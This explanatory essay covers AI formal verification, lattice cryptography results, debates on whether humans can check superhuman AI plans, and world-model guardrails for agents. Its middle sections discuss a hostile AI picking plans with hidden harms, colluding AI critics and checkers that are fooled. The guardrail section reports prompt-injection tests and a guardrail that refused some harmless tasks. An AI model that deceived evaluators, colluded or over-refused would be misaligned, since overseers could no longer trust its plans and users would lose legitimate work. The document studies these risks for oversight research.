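By October 2026, AI systems could write such proofs for software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read image files. For comparison, experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

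The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Each library has small test programs that pass a block of data to some of its functions. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

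EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 test programs free of crashes, memory errors and violations of conditions that the programmers had written into the code. According to OpenNET, the proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that could check every program for such failures, but Claude could study each of these programs and look for a proof that suited it.

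Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One bug caused the libexpat library, when given certain inputs, to write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, a kind of fault that attackers often exploit. In some cases Claude had to repair the code before it could prove anything, so the proof covers the repaired version and doesn't protect a firm still running the old one.

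The guarantee is also limited to programs that do one thing at a time, and to the functions that the test programs use. It applies to a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 chips are far more common, and announces a similar proof for a complete x86 program. Both projects work with the compiled machine instructions instead of the code that programmers write, so they don't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs.

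The largest limit is the specification. A tax program that calculated everyone's tax as zero would satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to the published standard for the zlib format. That is a much stronger result than proving the absence of crashes, but it was possible only because somebody had already written down exactly what zlib is supposed to do. No such document exists for most of what firms want from their software.

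### Where verified software has failed

The idea that proofs don't cover everything a program depends on is old, and researchers have looked for the gaps. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that let several computers share data and keep it consistent when machines fail. The developers of all three had written machine-checked proofs, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

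None of the 16 faults was in the verified protocol, the procedure by which the computers coordinate. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system, the disk and the network. In one system, the data could become inconsistent if the network delivered the same message twice. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The proofs had worked where they applied, and most of the faults came from wrong assumptions about what surrounded the verified code.

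People still find bugs in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the programmer kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The fuzzer exposed a memory fault in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. The proof covered the zlib program and relied on the assumption that the runtime worked correctly.

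The checking software can have faults too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. Claude's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The trick exploited a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a text string, which worked incorrectly for extremely large positions. Ilunga stresses that the bug wasn't in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such bugs are a reason to check an important proof with more than one tool, but they are a fairly small worry because a kernel is short enough for experts to examine closely.

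Besides the program that checks the proofs, people have to trust the specifications, which can be much longer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported proofs about the software that encrypts messages in Signal, a widely used messaging app. One AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The roughly 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip behaves. Nobody has to read the proofs, but someone has to read those 26,000 lines, because a mistake there could make the proofs true of the wrong thing.

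One property they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today still can't read that user's earlier messages. But the privacy of a Signal conversation also depends on who is in it. In March 2025, Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, reported that the US national security adviser had apparently added him by accident to a Signal group in which officials were discussing air strikes on Yemen. Nobody had broken the encryption, which only protects messages from people outside the conversation.

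### A checked proof about encryption

Sometimes the proof itself is the output that might have consequences. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography* by an internal Claude model, with proofs machine-checked in Lean. Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids of points with very many dimensions. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) explains that these grids are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard to navigate without one.

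Cryptographers developed these methods to resist future quantum computers, which could break much of the older encryption still in use. Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose regular patterns make the calculations faster. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. A practical attack would therefore affect a large share of internet traffic.

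The most prominent of the new results is a quantum algorithm that exploits the regular patterns. The number of steps it needs, leaving out some smaller factors, is

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the expression grows far more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected for an attack on these lattices.

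We can't tell from the formula whether anyone's messages are in danger. Both standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the formula becomes 2^(64c), where c is the value of poly(k). If c were 1, the attack would need about 2^64 steps, which large organisations can already manage on ordinary computers, but if c were 20, it would need 2^1280, which nobody will ever manage. The formula is compatible with both cases, though these figures are rough because they leave out smaller factors that also matter.

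Somebody therefore had to estimate how much computation the attack would need against the standards as they are. Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts. The panel used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the computation required. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The panel also pointed out that the speed-up appears as n grows, whereas ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher levels of security by increasing k.

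The formal statements also might not have matched what people were saying about them. In Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Richard DeMillo warns that a formally correct proof need not be equivalent to every claim in the published papers. He contrasts the results with news coverage that described the work as cracking advanced encryption.

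It is harder to judge how the attack will develop than what computing resources it needs now. CIRG expects that someone will improve it soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), thinks this may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources needed to increase k. Anthropic announced that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards. A proof assistant can't settle whether the standards will become easier to break, because that depends on what mathematicians and AI systems will discover.

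Firms and governments then had to decide what to do. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. It urged organisations to move faster to the new encryption, starting with the systems most at risk. CIRG had also recommended continuing the move, because a delay would leave people relying on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, and designers to make encryption methods easy to replace.

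Ryan advised organisations that already used the new standards to do nothing for the moment. They were more likely to expose their data by making a mistake while rushing to change their keys than by leaving the keys alone. That advice is based on experience of how engineers behave in a hurry and could not have been derived from any version of the theorem.

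## Whether people can judge a plan they could not have made

Lean's kernel can check a proof that no mathematician could have found, because every step has to follow from rules that people wrote down. Nobody has written such rules for a plan to end a drug shortage. Whether the plan works depends on how factories, pharmacists and patients behave, and an evaluator who doesn't know that may be unable to tell a good plan from a disastrous one.

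Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote the institute's essay, "AGI Ruin" (2022). Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who evaluates a system smarter than people will be in this position. The argument is spread over several of the essay's numbered points, and it can be put like this:

1. A plan that achieves something people can't achieve by themselves depends on facts about the world that they don't know.
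2. Nobody can work out the results of such a plan without those facts.
3. So people can't tell by inspecting the plan whether its results will be good.
4. So no plan is both powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI and safe to carry out because people have checked it.

The last step concerns what Yudkowsky calls a *pivotal act*, a single large action that stops everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. Yudkowsky reasons that if people could perform one without AI, they could do it now, so any pivotal act still to come will rely on something that an AI system has worked out and people haven't.

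Yudkowsky asks for much less than perfect foresight. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't call any of these difficulties impossible in principle, and thinks scientists could overcome them with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Facts that people lack and facts that they can check

In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but nobody knew its factors. At a meeting in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 2^67 − 1. Cole is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding these factors, but his audience needed only school arithmetic to check them.

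Yudkowsky writes in his essay that the AI system behind a pivotal act knows at least that a certain series of actions leads to the world people want. This is true of any good plan that nobody had thought of, and it does little to show that people couldn't judge the plan, because they might be able to confirm that it works from what they already know. Suppose an AI system draws up a rota for 400 nurses that is better than any manager could devise. A manager can still check that every ward has enough staff each night and that nobody works two shifts at once.

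Yudkowsky needs plans that depend on facts people don't know and couldn't work out in order to show that inspection fails. The air conditioner in the thirteenth century is one example. He is concerned less with unknown physics than with the human mind, which people understand poorly and which is subject to illusions, hypnosis and mania. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, because the game is fully understood, but in a contest over what people believe, people might watch its whole strategy and not understand why it worked.

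We don't know how often superhuman plans will be like the air conditioner. In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, says he thinks Yudkowsky is far too confident that AI systems will understand many things people don't. The systems might instead know much the same things slightly better, or understand less but think much faster. A fast thinker's plan could still take people years to check, but they wouldn't need any new physics.

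### A plan that comes with an explanation

In Yudkowsky's example, the people of the thirteenth century see only the design of an air conditioner. With a teacher, a clever student might understand it in a week. They already know that a wet hand feels cold in the wind, and the teacher could explain that a liquid takes up heat as it evaporates. They could feel a hand pump get hot as it squeezes air. An air conditioner evaporates a liquid indoors, then squeezes the vapour and pumps it to a coil outside, where it gives up its heat and turns back into a liquid.

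This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument. An evaluator who lacks a fact may learn it if the system that made the plan can supply it in a form the evaluator can test. A student who doubted the teacher could touch the outdoor coil to see whether it was hot.

But an explanation of why a machine works usually covers only the effect it was built for. Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. Around 1930, American companies replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. The chemist Thomas Midgley showed how safe one of these was by inhaling it and using his breath to put out a candle. The engineers knew why the air came out cold, and they were right that the gas wouldn't poison or burn anyone. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone.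 A full and honest account of the refrigerator in 1930 would have left this out, because nobody had thought to ask what CFCs would do in the atmosphere.

An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. It is itself an output, and its first effect is to change what the reader believes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations with almost 77,000 people about 707 political issues, and checked about 467,000 of the models' factual claims. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants had little reason to check anything, so an engineer reviewing a design would probably do better. Still, a reviewer's feeling of being convinced is poor evidence that the plan is good. A surprising prediction that comes true,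 such as a hot coil, is much better evidence.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Christiano's more general reply is that Yudkowsky's claim conflicts with practical experience. He writes that in almost every field of research and development, verifying work is much easier than producing it. For example, a physicist can take a year to find a derivation that a colleague can follow in an afternoon.

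John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks the intuition comes from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP. These are, roughly, the problems for which somebody who has a solution can quickly show that it is right, as Cole did, so checking is easy by definition. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding a solution. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

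A commenter replied that this was like asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", to decide whether it qualifies. But a twelve-inch pile is easy to make, so the customer can skip that decision and ask for a taller pile. In the same way, someone who orders a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop.

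Wentworth answered that checking is hard mainly because the checker has to cope with whatever arrives, including work by someone trying to fool them, rather than because of borderline cases. Asking for another attempt helps only if the customer notices something doubtful. If the supplier heaps the sand over an upturned bucket, the pile still measures twelve inches, and the customer has no reason to send it back.

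The two also disagreed about everyday cases. The commenter had pointed out that people find it easier to review scientific papers than to write them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if missing an error meant a death sentence. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write one under those conditions either, and that a reasonable chance of catching fraud is enough for people to delegate work to AI.

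Whether a reasonable chance of detection is enough depends on the stakes. A tax office that catches a third of cheats can deter many of the others and collect the money later, but an evaluator who misses two thirds of the plans that would cause a catastrophe has approved them.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out all flaws

There are two different things an evaluator might want to establish about a plan p. Let F(p, w) mean that the plan has the flaw w. An evaluator may want to show that the plan has a flaw,

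∃w F(p, w)

or that it has none,

∀w ¬F(p, w)

A single example is enough to prove that a plan has a flaw. If somebody points out that a hospital's new evacuation plan sends wheelchairs down a staircase, anyone can go and look at the staircase. To prove that the plan has no flaws, an evaluator has to check every way it might fail or find a general argument that covers them all, as a proof about averages can cover every pair of numbers.

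This difference explains why so many people think checking is easy. They are often thinking of cases where somebody has already said where to look. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if another model points to a possible bug, a person can much more easily decide whether it is real.

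In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether an AI critic could help people review code. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

When a critic finds a flaw, the evaluator can check it. It is less clear what the evaluator should conclude when the critic finds nothing. Let q be the probability that the plan has a serious flaw, and d the probability that the critic would find the flaw if there were one. If the critic never raises false alarms, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a flaw after a clean report as

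q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose q is 20 per cent. If the critic finds nine flaws out of ten, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw to about 2.4 per cent. If it finds only one in ten, a clean report lowers it only to about 18 per cent. A clean report from a second critic that also finds nine in ten would reduce the 2.4 per cent to 0.25 per cent if the two critics' misses were independent, but would change nothing if they always missed the same flaws.

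So the result depends on d, which is hard to measure for superhuman plans. A firm could plant flaws in a set of plans and count how many the critic finds, but its staff can only plant flaws they know about. In 1930, a critic could have passed any number of tests on poisonous and flammable gases and still missed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay made a similar point about repairs. An AI system might report problems one at a time, waiting for people to fix each one before reporting the next. People can easily confirm each report, but if they don't trust the system when it says that all is well, they never learn whether they have finished. A different commenter thought Wentworth had misunderstood what "verify" means in computer science, where the producer has to supply a proof along with the solution, and the evaluator can reject anything whose proof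 is too hard to follow. This works well for programs and theorems, but it is hard to say what would count as a proof that a plan contains no hidden trap.

Wentworth and the first commenter never agreed on how common undetectable flaws are. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were everywhere, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter replied that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. The entries the commenter had looked at were fairly easy for a layperson to understand once somebody had pointed out the trick. This supports the commenter's view, though the evidence comes from short programs by human authors.

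Critics could also fail on purpose. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines one superintelligence that designs tiny machines and another, with a different goal, that checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approves the design. This works only if each system can verify the other's commitments, which is a strong assumption. A more ordinary worry is that two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, will overlook the same things.

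### Buyers who don't know what to look for

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as an example. Wentworth expects that people who picked a random object in their house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly would usually find a flaw that mattered to them and was worth paying to fix. They hadn't noticed the flaw because they didn't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. Wentworth thinks that if people delegated AI safety research to AI systems, the research would be bad in the same way.

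One of Wentworth's examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which he and Christiano had argued about before. It takes in air from the room and uses some of it to carry heat out of the window. Warm air then leaks into the house through gaps to replace the air that was blown out. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels cold air and concludes that it works, but doesn't notice the warm draught under the door.

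The discussion below the essay adds harder cases. Someone who wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values can't check a shop assistant's recommendation, because they couldn't write down those values precisely. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best wouldn't settle the question, since they couldn't tell whether its assumptions about what they care about were right. The hospital's board couldn't choose a schedule for the same reason, even though it had a perfect forecast.

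A critic of the essay objected that shoppers don't need to find every possible improvement. They have an hour to choose and want something that makes their lives better. Civilisation depends on people using things they couldn't have made, and nearly everyone is better off with a mediocre refrigerator than with one they built themselves.

Checking a refrigerator takes less work than building one, as Wentworth's critics say, but the check can still be inadequate. If a plan took a million hours to produce and would take a hundred thousand to check properly, a firm that allows a week for checking will miss most of the flaws. This rarely matters for household goods, where the worst outcome is usually a wasted purchase. But if nobody can undo a plan, the evaluator needs to know how many serious flaws the check would miss, and can't work that out by comparing the effort of checking the plan with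 the effort of producing it.

Another way to avoid the conclusion is to reject the idea of a pivotal act, as Christiano does. AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, none of them decisive, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the risks convincingly enough to change what governments do. People could then approve a long series of modest plans, see how each one turned out and stop when something went wrong.

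That seems the most promising reply to Yudkowsky's final step, because it replaces inspection with experience wherever mistakes are small enough to survive. It works less well when the parts show their effects only in combination. Another example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay is a company that can't afford a full test of its product, which works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the product works is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If it fails, the workers can't easily find out which parts were wrong.

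### Nobody foresees everything

Nobody can foresee all the effects of even an ordinary action, such as having lunch. A rule against acting on plans whose effects people can't fully foresee would therefore seem to forbid every action, so an argument for that rule must be mistaken.

The philosopher James Lenman made a similar complaint in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) about consequentialism, the ethical theory that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who has killed almost everyone in a village but, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Less dramatic acts have enormous effects too. Delaying a stranger by a minute can change when that person's children are conceived, and therefore which children are born, in that generation and every later one. Lenman concludes that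 the consequences we can see are a tiny part of the total, so if rightness depends on the total, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

Hilary Greaves, in "Cluelessness" (2016), replies that most of this ignorance doesn't harm our decisions. Delaying the stranger might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not delaying them. If there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and a person can decide by the foreseeable effects. Greaves thinks another sort of ignorance is more serious. Someone who pays for mosquito nets saves children's lives and also affects the future size of the population. There are specific reasons to expect that change to be good and others to expect it to be bad, with no obvious way to weigh them.

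Greaves's reply explains why lunch is permissible. It is less reassuring about AI plans, because unforeseen effects cancel out only if nobody has chosen them. Suppose 1,000 plans look equally good to an evaluator, but each also has hidden effects, whose value follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of £1 million. If the system proposing a plan can't predict the hidden effects either, they will average zero. If it can predict them and aims to do harm, it will propose the worst of the thousand, whose hidden effects will average about −£3.2 million. If it aims to help, it will propose the best, whose hidden effects will average about +£3.2 million.

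The evaluator sees an equally attractive plan in all three cases. The cases differ in what the system knows and what it is trying to do, and the text of the plan may contain no sign of either. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison with people, saying that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan by an unaligned human who was equally clever and trying to fool them. A patient can reasonably accept a surgeon's plan without understanding it by relying on the surgeon's record and motives, but would be foolish to accept the same plan from an enemy with the same training.

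So the argument doesn't prove too much, but it proves less than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. It shows that inspection alone can't protect people from a hostile system that understands the world much better than they do. If the system is careless rather than hostile, or only slightly better informed than they are, inspection can catch many problems, and people can estimate how many by testing.

### How well experts judge research plans

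AI safety research provides one such test. Nobody can look up whether a research proposal is good, and researchers have to choose which ones to pursue before they have the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models can judge such proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

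At first, two researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. It reached 83 per cent when the researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though fewer than 20 pairs met that standard. Experts can apparently recognise a large difference in quality but often miss a small one.

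Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to work out why the researchers disagreed. In 23 per cent of cases, they had different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In the notation for consequences, these are disagreements about P and V respectively. In another 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal.

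The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a confident and clear preference. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60 per cent of the time, and the other models were close to chance. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models tended to favour the more direct answer, although they were instructed not to focus on directness.

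Baig and colleagues note that two of the models that scored near chance on this task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. But the scores do not support the idea that AI critics can already replace expert reviewers of research plans.

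The researchers might have done better with more time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *TASTE*, calculated that they had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and added that the models had used few tokens and hadn't searched the web. The test also measures agreement rather than correctness. Nobody carried out the proposals, so all ten researchers could have been wrong about the same one.

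Some evidence suggests that good presentation can mislead people judging a plan. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts reviewed a selection without knowing which came from AI. They rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in likelihood of success, so a reviewer who took good presentation as a sign of a good plan would overrate the AI proposals.

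Testing whether reviewers' opinions of a plan predict its results requires carrying the plan out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers were each randomly assigned a research idea, written by either a human expert or a language model. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who saw only the ideas had scored the model's higher. When reviewers read the finished papers, without knowing where the ideas had come from, scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, and the model's lead disappeared. Even specialists judging small projects in their own field needed to see the experiments to judge how well the ideas worked.

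## Forecasting what an AI agent's action will do

Reviewers can judge a research idea better after someone has carried it out, but the decision whether to let an agent delete a live database has to come before the deletion. Another AI system can predict what the deletion would do, and software can use that prediction to decide whether to allow it.

A *world model* predicts how the environment will change if an agent takes a given action. It estimates P(o | s, do(y)) in the notation for consequences. Language models can serve as world models because their training text describes what happens when people click buttons, run commands and spill water. A language model might have learned that Prisma wipes shadow databases, but it can't forecast what the firm will lose unless its input shows which database is at the address.

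### From a forecast to a decision

A *guardrail* is software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A guardrail that uses a world model works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model predicts the next state of the environment and any risks that might follow later.
3. If the predicted risk is below a threshold, the software carries out the action.
4. If it is above the threshold, the software sends the action back, usually with an explanation, and the agent proposes another.

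In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built such a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The world model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts in words what will change on the screen and whether the action will help or obstruct the task later. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.

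One example of a delayed risk is an agent that upgrades a computer's own copy of Python to get a project running. The project then works, so checking only the immediate effect would reveal no problem. But other software on the computer relied on the old version, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the operating system.

On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the safety rules from 87 to 99 per cent, and the share it completed from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, which tests whether agents follow malicious instructions planted in web pages, compliance with the safety rules rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. The agent also completed 97.6 per cent of the WASP tasks, 21.4 percentage points more than with a guardrail that judged actions without forecasting their later effects.

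The evidence about delayed harm is weaker than it appears from these figures, because SafePred's advantage on long-term risks comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them (93.2 per cent) with no guardrail, and in all 44 with SafePred.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that operate a phone. Its guardrail first rejects openly malicious requests. For other requests, a world model describes the screen each proposed tap would lead to and labels the tap safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. In one test, the agent opened an app and found an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. The guardrail stopped it from opening a share-trading app.

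Yu and colleagues used a score that counts carrying out a risky task four times as heavily as refusing a harmless one. For an agent built on a small Qwen model, SeerGuard reduced this score from 0.347 to 0.135. Judging by the published scores, the agent carried out about 13 per cent of the risky tasks, down from 43 per cent, and refused 17 of the 100 harmless tasks, up from none.

### Four agents with and without forecasts

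Results for a whole guardrail don't show whether the forecasts caused the improvement. Zhao and colleagues therefore examined the forecasts separately from the agents' use of them. They tested four agent models in two environments, one with office work governed by rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use, and one with simulated household chores, such as cleaning an electric fan.

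Each agent worked without forecasts, then with forecasts it could request and was free to ignore, and then with a gate that blocked any checked action the world model judged too risky. In the main experiments, the same model served as both agent and world model. The office figures below are safety scores out of 100, and the household figures are the percentage of chores the agent was confirmed to have finished safely.

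| Agent model | Office: no forecasts | Office: optional | Office: gate | Household: no forecasts | Household: optional | Household: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

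The gate raised all four models' office scores by 3 to 10 points. In the household tasks, it helped Gemini a good deal, but the other three models did slightly or clearly worse than with no forecasts. Optional forecasts lowered the office scores of two models and raised those of the other two.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra requested no forecasts in the household tasks, yet its result was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available, so a difference of that size is weak evidence that forecasts help or harm. Gemini's 12.6-point gain in the household tasks is less likely to be due to chance.

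The gate also reduced how much work some agents finished. GLM's score for completing office tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3 and Terra's from 89.8 to 85.2, while the other two agents' scores changed little. In the household tasks, Gemini, GLM and Terra each finished about 4 per cent fewer chores. Using a different model to make the Qwen agent's forecasts didn't remove the trade-off.

Checking every action also used many more tokens. The average office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts and 850,000 with the gate, or 6.3 times as many. The household tasks took 3.2 times as many. Each check sends the history and the rules to the world model again, and after each rejection the agent has to propose another action. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail meant to be more efficient, also lists the overhead per action as a weakness of using language models to look ahead.

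### Rare harms and the accuracy of forecasts

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs in which the researchers already knew which actions had broken a rule. Some models were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones.

When harm is rare, a less accurate forecaster can catch more harmful actions than a more accurate one. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A forecaster that calls every action safe is right 950 times, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but it misses all 50 harmful actions. Another forecaster catches 40 of the 50 but raises false alarms about 95 harmless actions. It is right 895 times, so it is only 89.5 per cent accurate, but its warnings could be used to prevent most of the harm.

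Two other measures are more informative. *Recall* is the share of harmful actions that the forecaster flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent.

Which forecaster is better depends on what the mistakes cost. If a harmful action costs £1,000 and a false alarm wastes £10 of somebody's time, the forecaster that never objects costs the firm £50,000 and the other costs it £10,950. If a harmful action also costs only £10, the totals fall to £500 and £1,050, and the firm would lose less by letting every action through.

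Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can look higher in tests than it would be in use. Yu and colleagues tested their world model on 102 unsafe and 102 safe recorded phone sessions. Their figures imply that it caught 81 of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 41 of the safe ones, so about two thirds of its alarms were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but only 5 per cent of sessions were unsafe, 1,000 sessions would produce about 40 correct alarms and 382 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

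### Looking further ahead

The delayed harms that world models are supposed to catch are also the hardest to forecast. Zhao and colleagues asked for forecasts up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, even when overall accuracy held steady, though some models did better again further ahead.

Forecasting is hard partly because the forecaster has to predict the agent as well as the environment. The agent's sixth command depends on the replies to its first five, so a mistake about any of those replies can make the forecast wrong. If each step of a forecast is right nine times out of ten, and one mistake makes everything after it wrong, a five-step forecast is right 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5) and a ten-step forecast only 35 per cent.

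Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, measured how well three language models could predict computer environments. The models correctly chose which of two screens would follow an action 77 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When they wrote a full procedure for a task, only 50 to 65 per cent of the procedures matched the software's instructions. The models apparently had a general idea of how such programs work but got the specific menus or the order of steps wrong.

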